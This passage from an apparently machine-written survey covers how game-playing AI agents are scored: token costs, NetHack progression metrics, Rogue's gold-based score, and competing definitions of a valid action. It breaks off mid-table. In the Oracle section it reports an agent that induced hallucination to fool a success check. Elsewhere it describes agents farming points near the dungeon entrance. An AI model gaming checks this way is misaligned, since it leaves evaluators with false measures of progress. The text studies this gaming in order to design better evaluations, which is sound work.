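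Another option is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces old history with a summary. In Remnant, this cut GPT-5's average token use by 29 percent, to 36,850 per step. GPT-5 completed two stages instead of three, although it did better on side goals such as defeating enemies. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, used 76 percent fewer tokens and completed no stages instead of one. Writing summaries also takes tokens, so adding them to an agent that already retrieved only a few relevant memories at each step raised its average from 2,051 to 2,210 tokens per step.

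With caching, trimming the history can cost more than keeping it. Dropping the oldest observation at every step changes the text near the beginning of the request, so the provider charges full price for nearly everything after it. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a sliding window of 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents per step, while a full history of 50,000 tokens, with all but the newest 500 cached, costs about 5 cents. The full history remains cheaper until it approaches 100,000 tokens. Trimming rarely and in large blocks keeps some of the savings from both caching and a shorter history.

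The price difference between models also depends on the length of the history. For example, a step that adds 500 new input tokens and 200 output tokens costs 1.5 cents with Astra and 1.2 cents with Claude Fable 5.2 at the start of a run. When the history contains 50,000 cached tokens, the same step costs 6.5 cents with Astra and 2.2 cents with Fable. The gap widens because Fable's price per cached token is a fifth of Astra's.

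The estimated cost of a run can depend heavily on how much of its input comes from the cache. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) estimates the cost of a rival system by Rodionov to compare it with that of its own puzzle-playing agent. Rodionov's runs went through a subscription, and 97 to 98 percent of their input came from the cache. At that cache rate, two of the runs would cost $2,720 and $3,100. Rodionov's preliminary tests with ordinary paid access had fewer cache hits and cost about five times as much, which would bring the same two runs to roughly $13,600 and $15,500.

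### Tokens next to dollars

A dollar figure should be reported with the token counts and the date of the price list used. With the token counts, a reader can work out what the same run would cost today. Lehmann and colleagues state that they priced their first experiments at July 2026 rates.

A single token total doesn't show how usage varies between runs or how much they cost. The 16 runs that Zhang and colleagues made on four of their games took 8,000 steps and about 135 million tokens, or roughly 17,000 tokens per step. The four runs with full history used 55,000 to 63,000 tokens per step and accounted for 87 percent of the total, while the other twelve used 2,300 to 3,700 per step. The price also depends on the type of token. At Astra's rates, 135 million tokens would cost $135 if they were all cached input, $1,350 if they were all new input and $6,750 if they were all output.

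The text-adventure test *TextQuests* gives a detailed breakdown. Each model played 25 games for 500 steps, with its full history but no hints. The last column below applies Astra's prices to all three models, so the costs differ only because of token use. It excludes charges for writing to the cache.

| Model | Total tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost at Astra's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
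| o3 | 481 million | 21 million | 450 million | 10 million | $1,160 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 527 million | 2 million | 522 million | 3.1 million | $697 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 million | 4 million | 456 million | 0.7 million | $531 |

Claude Opus 4 used more tokens than o3 but would cost 40 percent less. Much of the difference comes from reasoning. OpenAI's o3 produced about 800 output tokens per step, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, produced 56. The harness keeps only a brief explanation and the chosen command in the history, so long reasoning is billed only once. If it stayed in the history, it would be billed again, at the cached price, on every later step. Adding a reflection at each step had a similar effect in *AgentOdyssey*, raising GPT-5's average from 51,857 to 125,239 tokens.

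### What more spending buys

In *TextQuests*, models that produced more tokens generally got further, but the gains shrank beyond a certain amount. The researchers point out that many steps, such as walking to the next room, need little thought. At the same price per token, o3 would cost more than twice as much as GPT-4.1. It passed 31 percent of the games' checkpoints, and GPT-4.1 passed 23 percent. Because the two models differ in other ways too, the comparison cannot show how much of o3's lead came from its longer reasoning.

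Longer runs provide a cleaner test because the model stays the same. When the researchers extended the limit from 500 to 800 steps, GPT-5's progress without hints rose from 37.8 to 41.2 percent. It gained 7.6 points per 100 steps over the first 500 steps and 1.1 per 100 over the last 300. The later steps also had longer histories. If each step adds the same amount of text, the last 300 steps took about 1.6 times as much input as the first 500, and each point of progress took about 17 times as many input tokens. An average over all 800 steps would largely hide this change. Other models gained between 2 and 5 points from the extra steps.

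The Zork test lists cost per 100 actions directly. Every player got the game's manual, a map and a guide to beating it.

| Player | Score (of 350) | Actions | Cost per 100 actions | Cost of run | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 222 | 348 | $22.76 | $79 | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 15 (doubtful) | 400 | $32.61 | $130 | – |
| Human | 350 | 360 | $11.10 | $40 | $0.11 |

The score of 15 is probably an error, since Affine Layer also describes GPT-5.4 Pro as the best model so far and says that it almost finished the game. Correcting the score would not change the ranking by cost, because even with a perfect score, GPT-5.4 Pro would have cost $0.37 per point, slightly more than o3-pro. However, each model played only once. The human's cost depends on an assumed wage. At five seconds per action, $11.10 per 100 actions is about $80 an hour. At $20 an hour, the human would have beaten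 the game at a cost of $10.

Lehmann and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Scores go up to 100 and depend on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 played 25 games under four arrangements. In the first, it reasoned directly. In the second, it could write its own program to simulate the game, and in the third, it could ask a second agent to write one. In the fourth, the second agent stepped in automatically to repair the simulator when its predictions failed.

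| Arrangement | Score | Levels | Actions | Total cost | Cost per 100 actions | Cost per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 79.1 | 157 | 12,997 | $6,110 | $47 | $39 |
| Own simulator | 85.4 | 162 | 11,576 | $7,660 | $66 | $47 |
| Simulator on request | 88.5 | 166 | 10,354 | $6,510 | $63 | $39 |
| Automatic repair | 83.1 | 162 | 9,442 | $9,020 | $96 | $56 |

The setup with automatic repair took the fewest actions and cost the most. Its ranking therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to limit actions, perhaps because each one moves a real robot, or computing costs. Direct reasoning cost 25 percent less per 100 actions than using a simulator on request, but practically the same per level. The agent with the simulator completed nine more levels for an extra $400.

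The ranking also depends on the budget. Lehmann and colleagues cut off the recorded games at lower spending limits and recalculated the scores. At $100 per game, direct reasoning scored higher than both the agent with its own simulator and the one with automatic repair, because building a simulator had not yet raised their scores enough to make up for the money spent on it. The agent with a simulator on request had 86.6 points at $250 per game and gained only 1.9 more by $750. The scores at the lower limits are somewhat too high because the cost records missed some calls.

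Once agents reach the maximum score, cost may be the only remaining difference between them. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on the same games with 6,641 actions, at an estimated cost of $2,986. Less than four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100 with 6,626 actions for about $31. The cost per 100 actions fell from $45 to 47 cents. Some of the saving came from changes to the harness. The harness for Opus 5 called a model around every action, while the revised harness lets the agent commit to several actions at once and interrupts them if something unexpected happens in the game.

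### Counting the cost of learning

The Bottom-Up Agent and SAG-Agent improve with practice, so their cost depends on whether practice rounds are included. Du and colleagues had the Bottom-Up Agent play four rounds of Slay the Spire, each limited to 100 steps, and let it keep its skills from one round to the next. The rounds cost $2.66, $2.28, $2.58 and $2.41, and the agent cleared 6, 7, 8 and 8 floors. The last round cost $0.30 per floor. Including the three earlier rounds raises the cost of clearing those eight floors to $9.93, compared with $9.80 for GPT-4o with priors, which also cleared eight.

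GPT-4o had help that its $9.80 does not cover, since a person wrote the summary of the game. Practice can also pay for itself if the agent goes on to play many games:

cost per run with learning = cost of learning ÷ number of later runs + cost of one later run

The Bottom-Up Agent's first three rounds cost $7.52. If every later round costs $2.41, the average cost per later round, including the cost of the first three, is $9.93 for one later round, $3.16 for ten and $2.49 for a hundred. An evaluator should therefore report the cost of learning separately so that readers can spread it over the number of runs they expect to make.

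The $7.14 run is harder to classify. A run's cost covers all the tokens used in it, so the cost of the agent's first run includes learning. If the agent kept its skills for the second and third runs, those would look cheaper than they were, because their costs would leave out that learning. SAG-Agent has the same problem in Civilization V, where the cost of a 100-step round fell from $3.00 to $2.70 over four rounds as the number of turns it played per round rose from 65 to 115. The last round cost 2.3 cents per turn, or 9.7 cents if the earlier rounds count as preparation for it.

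Failed and repeated attempts cost money too. Lehmann and colleagues at first left out some of the calls their agents made around service interruptions, and had to correct their costs. Even the corrected total for Opus 5 excludes $150 of calls, about 5 percent of the bill, that were lost to an interruption before the agent could act on them. Selective reruns are a larger concern because they also raise the score, so the reported cost should include every attempt, not just the better one. PRO-LONG's developers reran their agent on some ARC-AGI-3 games and kept the better result for each, which raised their score from 94.6 to 97.4 and their reported cost from about $1,500 to $1,750.

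## NetHack and Rogue: points against depth

Cost per floor is useful only if each floor brings the agent closer to winning. This is true in Slay the Spire, where points also come mostly from floors climbed. NetHack awards points for many other things, and an agent can score plenty of points while staying near the entrance.

To win NetHack, a player must descend through more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor and return to the surface, which players call *ascending*. Two numbers measure progress through the game. The *dungeon level* is the depth of the floor, counted from 1 at the entrance. The *experience level* measures the character's strength from 1 to 30 and rises mainly through killing monsters.

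### What NetHack gives points for

The official score rewards killing monsters, identifying objects, eating food, collecting gold and items, and winning, according to Paglieri and colleagues. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) also lists the depth reached. These tend to go together in a normal game, since a player who gets deeper has usually fought more monsters and found more gold. The score is also convenient for training an agent by trial and error, because wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would almost never receive a reward.

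But the easiest points are often near the entrance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition for game-playing programs, stayed on the early levels and killed one monster after another, which got them no closer to the Amulet. Going deeper would have put their supply of points at risk, because the monsters there are more dangerous.

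Winning scores vary widely, so no particular score marks the halfway point of the game. Paglieri and colleagues note that players have won with a few hundred thousand points and with several million, and Cupiał and colleagues add that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low.

A few very high scores can also dominate an average. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten new games and then revise their own notes and tools, repeating this for 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its average from about 2,000 points to about 6,000. In a batch of ten, a single game of 20,000 points would add 2,000 to the average, as much as the agent's starting average. The median is a safer summary, and Singh and colleagues plot it next to the average dungeon level.

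### Turning two levels into a chance of winning

Paglieri and colleagues replaced the score in BALROG with a measure based on human play. They took a large set of games by human players and recorded the dungeon levels and experience levels that each player reached and whether the player won. For each dungeon level, they then calculated how often players who got there went on to win, and they did the same for each experience level. An agent's result is the higher of its two values:

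progression = max(P(win | dungeon level *d*), P(win | experience level *x*))

Here *d* and *x* are the highest levels the agent reached, and P(win | …) is the share of human games with that level that were won. The starting position counts as 0 percent and a win as 100 percent.

The two curves appear in the paper as graphs, but a reader can recover a value from the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing five games with images, averaged 0.48 percent with a standard error of 0.48. When no result can be negative, the average equals the standard error only if a single game scored above zero. That game must have scored 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 percent. In it, the model reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4, so

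max(P(win | dungeon level 3), P(win | experience level 4)) = 2.4%

About one in 42 human players who reached the level with the higher value went on to win. The lower value does not affect the result.

A second value comes from Cupiał and colleagues, who use the same measure. In one of their tests, Gemma3-4B, a small open model, left the first level in 14 percent of its games and averaged 0.23 percent on the measure across all of them. If its other games scored zero, the games that got past the first level averaged about 1.6 percent. Nearly all of those games ended on dungeon level 2 or 3.

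### Where the measure falls short

The early part of the curve is nearly flat. In the same study, GPT-5 reached dungeon level 5.73 on average, but its average progression was only 4.64 percent, so the first five or six levels account for about 5 of the 100 points. This is reasonable for a measure of the chance of winning, since most human players who get that far still lose. But it makes weak agents harder to compare, because an obvious difference in play may change the score by only a point or two.

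For weak agents, it is easier to look at how many games reach a given depth. Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models with three kinds of controls: single game commands, such as a step north; 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster; and both together. These are the averages across the models for commands alone and skills alone:

| Controls | Reached level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 8 | Level 10 |
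|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 13% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Skills | 72% | 29% | 12% | 4% | 0.4% |

The same comparison by progression is 0.69 percent against 1.98 percent, which makes the difference look much smaller. Models with both commands and skills averaged 1.88 percent.

The measure can also overrate an agent that dives. Suppose an agent digs down to dungeon level 11 and dies there at experience level 1. Under BALROG's rule, depth alone would determine the result, so the game would count the same as one in which a strong, well-equipped character reached level 11. Human players who reach level 11 have usually fought through most of the levels above and picked up armour and weapons, so their success rate is a poor predictor for a beginner who has tunnelled past everything. The official score may be the better guide here, because the agent would have earned few points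 for monsters and gold.

Evaluators could instead look up how often human players won from a given combination of dungeon level and experience level, such as dungeon level 11 at experience level 1. That would correct the overrating in principle, but there may be too few such games for a reliable estimate. It is simpler to publish both levels next to the combined figure.

Depth is also ambiguous because the dungeon has side branches. The Gnomish Mines branch off from one of the upper levels and don't lead to the Amulet. Cupiał and colleagues count the deepest level reached anywhere, and GPT-5 entered the Mines in 47 percent of its games with skills, so some of its depth may have come from the Mines. A player who has taken the Amulet also has to climb all the way back, and the measure doesn't register the climb until the player wins.

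The percentages depend on the people whose games went into the curves. A group with more beginners would have a lower success rate from the same level. Agents also have different strengths from people, so a progression of 25 percent does not mean the agent had a one-in-four chance of winning.

### Results since 2024

The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57 percent over five games, about what Gemma3-4B earned for getting past the first level. The test's documentation, BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, lists GPT-4o at 0.37 percent and four of the nine text-only models at zero. In some games, the model ended play almost immediately by walking out of the dungeon entrance. When asked, the models knew this was dangerous, as they did with the rotten food.

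Later models did somewhat better with BALROG's standard agent. *AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports leaderboard averages of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 2.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.8 percent for the older Gemini 3 Pro. The last figure has a standard error of 3.2, so one good game probably raised it a lot. Four games at 3.6 percent and one at 19.6 percent would produce exactly that average and error. The older Gemini model may be ahead only by luck.

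Wu and colleagues also built their own agent around Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and let it keep notes in files. A stronger model read the records of its games and rewrote the prompts and the layout of the files, which raised average progression from 0.42 to 1.57 percent. Training a copy of the model to manage the notes raised the average to 1.85 percent, close to that of Claude Opus 4.5. Progression more than quadrupled overall, but the gain was only 1.4 percentage points, and each average comes from five games. The improvement could amount to getting one or two dungeon levels further down.

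Newer models with better tools get much further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that writes every observation and action to a log, which the agent searches with programs it writes itself. Each agent played five games in a row on the same seed and kept its log from one game to the next. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five games averaged 24.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for the same agent without the log. With the open model Kimi K3, the log raised the average from 5.1 to 11.3 percent.

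This comparison needs the version without the log, because the best of five games will usually be better than a single game even if the agent learns nothing. The fixed seed may also help the agent, because remembering where it died or where it found the stairs gives it an advantage over one in an unfamiliar dungeon.

Fox and colleagues also compare the best individual games:

| Model | Harness | Best game | Number of games |
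|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox | 12.56% | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG's standard agent | 20.61% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG, first game on each seed | 25.66% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | PRO-LONG, five games on each seed | 37.9% | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG, five games on each seed | 40.8% | 50 |

Glyphbox, from the blog Vaguely Aligned, is a harness built for NetHack, with commands for finding paths and exploring automatically. GPT-5.6 had ten games in which to beat GPT-6 Astra's best of five, so its lead in first games is weak evidence that its harness is better.

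All of these games fall short of GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 win, which Kenny describes and which counts as 100 percent. The same model got no further than 20.61 percent in its five games with BALROG's standard agent, which has no tools and sees only the last 16 observations. A leaderboard entry measures one model in one harness, and the same model can do far better in another.

The October study by Singh and colleagues reports points and depth instead of progression, so its results don't fit into this table. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of six models to show a reliable improvement over the 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had learned most efficiently in board games, fell from about 570 to 420.

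### When score and progression disagree

Cupiał and colleagues report score, progression and depth for the same games, usually 64 for each combination of model and control type. When the 14 models all use skills, score and progression rank them in the same order, except that two pairs of adjacent models swap places. In one pair, Qwen-3.5-27B has 529 points and 3.41 percent progression, while Gemma-4-31B has 569 points and 3.21 percent. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

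The measures disagree more when the agents play in different ways. The researchers also trained two small models by trial and error, using the change in the official score as the reward. The table compares some of the trained and untrained agents in pairs:

| Agent | Score | Progression | Average deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, single commands | 171 | 1.45% | 1.05 |
| Gemma3-27B, skills | 140 | 1.26% | 2.09 |
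| Llama-3.1-8B, single commands, trained | 203 | 1.54% | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, skills, untrained | 178 | 1.59% | 2.48 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, single commands, trained | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills, untrained | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| GPT-5, skills, untrained | 1,279 | 4.64% | 5.73 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills, trained | 1,016 | 5.25% | 5.86 |

In each of the first three pairs, the agent with single commands has more points, but the agent with skills gets about one level deeper. Progression, though meant to correct the score, is also higher for the agent with single commands in two of these pairs and practically equal in the third. This is because progression also counts experience level. Gemma-4-31B's average depth of 1.05 means that at most three of its 64 games went below the first level, so nearly all of its 1.45 percent progression must have come from gaining experience there. An agent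 that fights near the entrance can therefore raise its progression as well as its score, at least at first.

Training on the score had the same effect. With single commands, both small models increased their scores about ninefold but descended less than half a level deeper. Llama's progression rose from 0.12 to 1.54 percent and Qwen's from 0.29 to 1.94 percent. They had most likely learned to survive and fight on the first levels.

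However, a reward based on points doesn't always keep an agent near the entrance. When Qwen trained with skills, the same reward took it from level 2.45 to level 5.51. With skills, an agent can find the stairs and go down in a few decisions, so depth and points can rise together. With single commands, it has to get dozens of small moves right to reach the next level, but it may earn points by fighting a monster that comes to it. The trained Qwen in the last row first learned from games played by a larger model, which brought it slightly deeper. It is ahead of GPT-5 on progression and behind it on points, though chance could account for either difference.

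Skills also cut the average cost per game from $4.35 to $0.59, mainly because the model made about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5 accounts for more than 80 percent of the $4.35 average. Its games cost $50.41 each and reached level 1.50 with single commands, compared with $6.44 and level 5.73 with skills.

### Rogue: a score made of gold

Rogue itself provides a simpler example. Rogue-Bench tests language models on it and ranks them by a score that depends only on gold. Its results page, *Leaderboard*, lists 30 runs from May 2026, and the same formula gives the score in every one:

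score = 0.9 × gold, rounded down

The five best runs belong to Rog-O-Matic, an older program written specifically for Rogue, which plays slightly better than human experts:

| Dungeon level | Gold | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 283 | 254 |
| 4 | 517 | 465 |
| 5 | 285 | 256 |
| 7 | 725 | 652 |
| 9 | 1,026 | 923 |

One run that ended on level 4 scored 80 percent more than the run that ended on level 5. Across the five runs, score still tends to rise with depth, because a player who visits more levels can pick up more gold. Someone who saw only the best and worst runs could easily mistake the score for a measure of depth.

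The language models' runs are too short for this to happen. All the runs use the same seed, and in many of them the models found exactly 6 gold, probably from the same pile. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked up 6 gold on the first level in four of its runs and scored 5 each time. In its remaining run, which was its deepest, it reached level 2 without finding any gold and scored zero.

The ranking of the models has the same problem. GPT-5.4-mini is last with zero points, although it reached level 2 in two of its five runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reached level 2 only once but have 5 points, the same as Kimi K2.6, which reached it four times. DeepSeek V4 Flash leads the language models with 23 points because the ranking uses the best of five runs. Its median score is zero, lower than Haiku's median of 5.

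Speed also affects these results because each run is limited to ten minutes. All of Haiku's runs ended at the limit, after 59 to 77 decisions. GPT-5.4-mini made 423 decisions in its one run that lasted the full ten minutes. A limit on the number of decisions would separate the quality of a model's play from the speed of its provider's computers.

### The Oracle on the first level

Replacing points with a milestone does not guarantee that the agent makes progress. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Martin Klissarov and colleagues in which an agent had to find NetHack's Oracle, a character on one of levels 4 to 9. This seemed a good test of general ability because it requires exploring, fighting and surviving for several levels. The agent learned by trial and error, with extra rewards based on a language model's judgment of what looked like progress. It succeeded in 40 percent of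 its games, which no earlier method had managed.

The researchers found that the agent was spending all its time on the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made the character hallucinate, and in NetHack a hallucinating character sees every monster change into a different one at each step. Eventually, a monster next to the character looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a success.

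Earlier agents had trained in the same environment without finding this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had helped their agent explore better and come across rarer parts of the game. A check that has worked for years may therefore fail with a stronger agent.

Recording the depth at each success would have made the false ones easy to catch, because the Oracle is never on the first level and hallucination doesn't move the character to another level.

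## What counts as a valid action

The Oracle experiment went wrong because its success check tested only for a symbol next to the character. A valid-action rate depends on a similar check at every step, so an agent can have a rate near 100% under one study's check and 50% under another's.

### Three definitions

BalatroBench tests language models on Balatro, a roguelike card game in which the player scores points by making poker hands. The model acts through *tool calls*, commands in a fixed format that the harness can read and pass to the game. Each response falls into one of three groups:

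- a valid call that the game can execute in its current state
- a valid call that the game cannot execute in its current state
- no valid call

These counts give a valid-action rate:

share executed = 100 × executable calls ÷ all responses

The leaderboard ranks models by the average round they reach, so an invalid call lowers a model's rank only if it hurts the model's play. It also lists each model's average input tokens, output tokens, seconds and cost per call, with cost in thousandths of a dollar. A model that costs $0.01 per call costs $1 per 100 calls, but if the game can execute only 80 percent of the calls, it costs $1.25 per 100 executed calls.

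Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, tested models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, with up to 100 actions per task. Some agents used the mouse and keyboard, while others chose from a list of game commands such as "jump". The researchers pool the actions from all runs and calculate

invalid-action rate = 100 × (1 − valid actions ÷ proposed actions)

They divide invalid actions into replies with no readable tool call and calls outside the allowed actions. The second group includes a mouse click in a keyboard-only game, or a command to craft a workbench if the harness has no such command. A permitted key press counts as valid whatever it does in the game. The harness also corrects small slips before counting, such as accepting "left" for the left arrow key, which helps keep the rate of invalid actions low.

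The strictest of the three definitions comes from Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, a test on small arcade games that the model sees as a grid of letters and symbols. A step is *meaningful* only if the reward changes or the action visibly changes the grid:

meaningful-step ratio = 100 × meaningful steps ÷ all steps

Waiting and walking into a wall do not count as valid actions. Neither do moves that cancel each other out within four steps, such as a step left followed by a step right.

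### Five actions, three results

The table applies the tests from BalatroBench, GameWorld and GVGAI-LLM, in that order, to five actions in a hypothetical game. The game has commands for moving, waiting, buying cards and opening a menu, and it accepts a move towards a wall but leaves the character where it is.

| Action | Can the game execute it? | Is it a permitted call? | Does it change the grid or reward? |
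|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | No | No | No |
| Move into a wall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wait | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buy a card without enough money | No | Yes | No |
| Open a menu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share that passes | 60% | 80% | 0% |

If the agent also made five useful moves, its valid-action rate would be 80, 90 or 50 percent, depending on the test. Of its other actions, only the malformed call gets the same result under all three tests. The screen-change test behind ERR would give a different rating again, since it would accept the menu click and probably reject the move into the wall.

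The result of even a single test can depend on how the game handles an action. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a study of how models react to failed moves, the program running the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rejects a step into a wall as illegal. The same step would count as executable in a game that accepts it and leaves the character in place. The study separates illegal moves from legal but losing ones, which is sensible because none of the three tests above detects a bad move that works as intended.

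Requiring a valid action to change the game excludes a lot of aimless play but, like the screen-change test, penalises useful moves with little visible effect. Ouyang and colleagues describe a stretch of Flappy Bird in which the right action alternates between flapping and doing nothing, although the screen hardly changes. A NetHack player who rests to recover health also makes progress that a map of the level would not show. In some of Li and colleagues' games, the first press of a direction only turns the character, and a second press moves it. If the grid shows the same letter whichever way the character faces, the necessary turn counts as a wasted step.

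Enemies that move on their own cause the opposite error, because the grid changes at every step whatever the agent does. Excluding waits helps, but an evaluator who only compares the grid before and after each action will still credit the agent with changes it did not cause.

### Bad format, unknown rules or poor perception

Two agents with the same invalid-action rate may need different fixes. GLM-4.6V had the highest rate in GameWorld, 8.3 percent, and replies without a readable tool call accounted for 7.6 percentage points of it. Models often produce such replies when they reason so long that they reach their output limit before finishing the call, or when they describe their move in prose. A higher output limit or a simpler format might remove most of these errors without making the model better at the games.

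A model can give a readable answer and still choose a move that the rules forbid. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test on the board game Ludo, gives the model a description of the rules and asks for a move. Qwen-2.5-7B chose illegal moves about 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It made no illegal moves in three groups of positions where it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one. The model could evidently produce a readable answer, so its trouble was probably working out which moves the rules allowed.

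Stating a rule in the prompt may not stop a model from breaking it. In the strategy game used in *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a player cannot train a unit in an occupied city. After the researchers added this rule to the prompt, attempts to break it still made up 75 percent of the invalid moves by a small Llama model and 43 percent of those by a small Ministral model. The models may have failed to apply the rule or to detect that the city was occupied. Marking the available cities in the observation would help distinguish these explanations.

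*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test on Chinese chess, provides a better way to look for problems with perception because the same models play with a full view of the board and with restricted observations. The figures are the percentages of trials that ended with an invalid action or a missing command:

| Model | Full view | Restricted view |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.8 | 93.8 |
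| Mistral Large 3 | 1.1 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 rarely made a fatal error with the full view, so they must have been able to follow the rules and the format reasonably well. Their errors most likely came from failing to track a partly hidden position. Qwen 3.7 Max forfeited far more often with the full view, so poor perception is an unlikely cause. An evaluator would have to read its rejected replies to find the cause.

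With mouse control, the invalid-action rate may not reflect poor perception, because an agent that misjudges a button's position and clicks beside it has still made a permitted click. The screen-operating model UI-TARS-1.5-7B had a valid-action rate of 99.6 percent by GameWorld's definition, whereas UI-TARS-1.5 had an ERR of 54 to 92 percent in Slay the Spire and Civilization V. The games also differ, but the different definitions alone would probably produce a large gap.

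Li and colleagues tried to fix perception by labelling each object with its row and column. Without the labels, GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, won none of 25 games in either Aliens or Escape. With them, it won two in Aliens and one in Escape, gains so small that they could easily be luck. It still won nothing in four other games.

A command can also fail because of its wording. *SGG-REFLACT* (Jung and Jung, 2026) tested agents in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. One agent had to mix violet paint. It found the paints and picked up a cup, then issued nine badly phrased commands to pour or use it, and the simulator rejected them all. Another agent using the same model wrote "pour wood cup containing blue paint into bowl" and finished the task in eight actions.

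Jung and Jung nevertheless argue that most rejected actions come from the agent losing track of the situation. Part of their evidence is that the rejection rate rises sharply during an episode. For the ReflAct method running on Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 14.5 percent in the first third of the actions to 71.4 percent in the last third. A model's basic ability to follow the format should not get so much worse in a few dozen steps. The rate also rose in episodes the agent eventually solved, from 2.6 to 37.0 percent.

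This is decent evidence against random typing errors, but the later steps may require more difficult commands. In the paint task, looking around and picking up a cup were easier to phrase than pouring. With GPT-4o and Llama, 22 to 32 percent of the invalid actions repeated an action that the simulator had already rejected. The models could have repeated these actions because they misinterpreted the situation or because they failed to find another way to phrase the command. Jung and Jung leave sorting these errors in detail to later work.

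### Valid actions and success

Ouyang and colleagues measure success by the share of tasks completed and progress by how far the agent got towards each target. Here are some of their 18 agents, with all figures in percent:

| Agent | Controls | Invalid actions | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | Game commands | 8.3 | 30.8 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Game commands | 2.7 | 30.6 | 12.4 |
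| Qwen3-VL-30B | Mouse and keyboard | < 0.1 | 30.8 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Game commands | < 0.1 | 30.8 | 13.5 |
| OpenAI Computer Use | Mouse and keyboard | 0.0 | 35.8 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Game commands | 0.0 | 41.9 | 21.2 |

The nine agents with an invalid-call rate of 0.0 percent all made more than 35 percent progress, so the better models tend to make fewer invalid calls. But the rate cannot rank these nine, and it is a poor guide to progress among the weaker agents. GLM-4.6V made the same progress as Qwen3-VL-235B despite its many unreadable replies. Qwen3-VL-30B made hardly any invalid calls with the mouse and keyboard and 2.7 percent with game commands, yet its progress was practically the same. When the researchers repeated the whole test ten times with each kind of control, its progress averaged 30.9 and 30.7 percent.

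All these agents are also far from playing well. A person who had never seen the games made 64.1 percent progress with the same limit of 100 actions. The best agent made 41.9 percent with no recorded invalid actions, so its remaining problems were in which actions it chose and when it took them.

The stricter definition in GVGAI-LLM does not predict success much better. Across 118 games, GPT-4o-mini averaged 49.7 percent meaningful steps and won 10.3 percent of the time. In X-Racer, 94.5 percent of its steps were meaningful, but it never won. It won every game of Surround, where only 22.1 percent of its steps were meaningful. Games differ in how many meaningful steps they require, so a rate pooled across games depends heavily on which ones the evaluator includes.

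Across 2,250 plays by nine models in six of these games, the correlation between the meaningful-step ratio and winning was 0.21. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in wins (0.21²). Li and colleagues found a larger difference in how wasted steps were distributed:

| | Won games | Lost games |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in which the character stayed in place | 46% | 62% |
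| Longest run of such steps | 14 | 137 |
| Steps that reversed the previous move | 18% | 15% |

The researchers describe the long runs as the agent bumping into walls. In one common failure, the agent sees a key behind a wall and keeps walking into the wall instead of going around it. The overall rate alone doesn't show how often an agent gets stuck like this. However, lost games tend to last longer, which leaves more room for a long run. A character can also stay in place because it is waiting or shooting.

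Reversals were slightly more common in won games, even though the definition of a meaningful step excludes moves that cancel each other. Li and colleagues suggest this is because successful agents explore and correct failed plans. The pooled data cannot confirm this, because the stronger models may reverse more often in all their games. In the hand-designed Sokoban levels, Gemini 3 Flash had some of the highest reversal rates but won only 4 percent of its games.

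Jung and Jung compare agents that use the same model but different methods of reasoning. NoThinking acts without writing down any reasoning, and ReAct writes a thought before each action. Plan-and-Act makes a plan at the beginning. ReflAct compares the current situation with the final goal at every step. SGG-ReflAct, the researchers' own method, first divides the task into four sub-goals and compares the situation with the current one. BeamSGG-ReflAct does the same after searching among several candidate plans. These are the results for GPT-4o on 211 ScienceWorld tasks:

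| Method | Invalid actions | Actions per task | Accepted actions per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoThinking | 20.9% | 24.7 | 19.5 | 53.6% |
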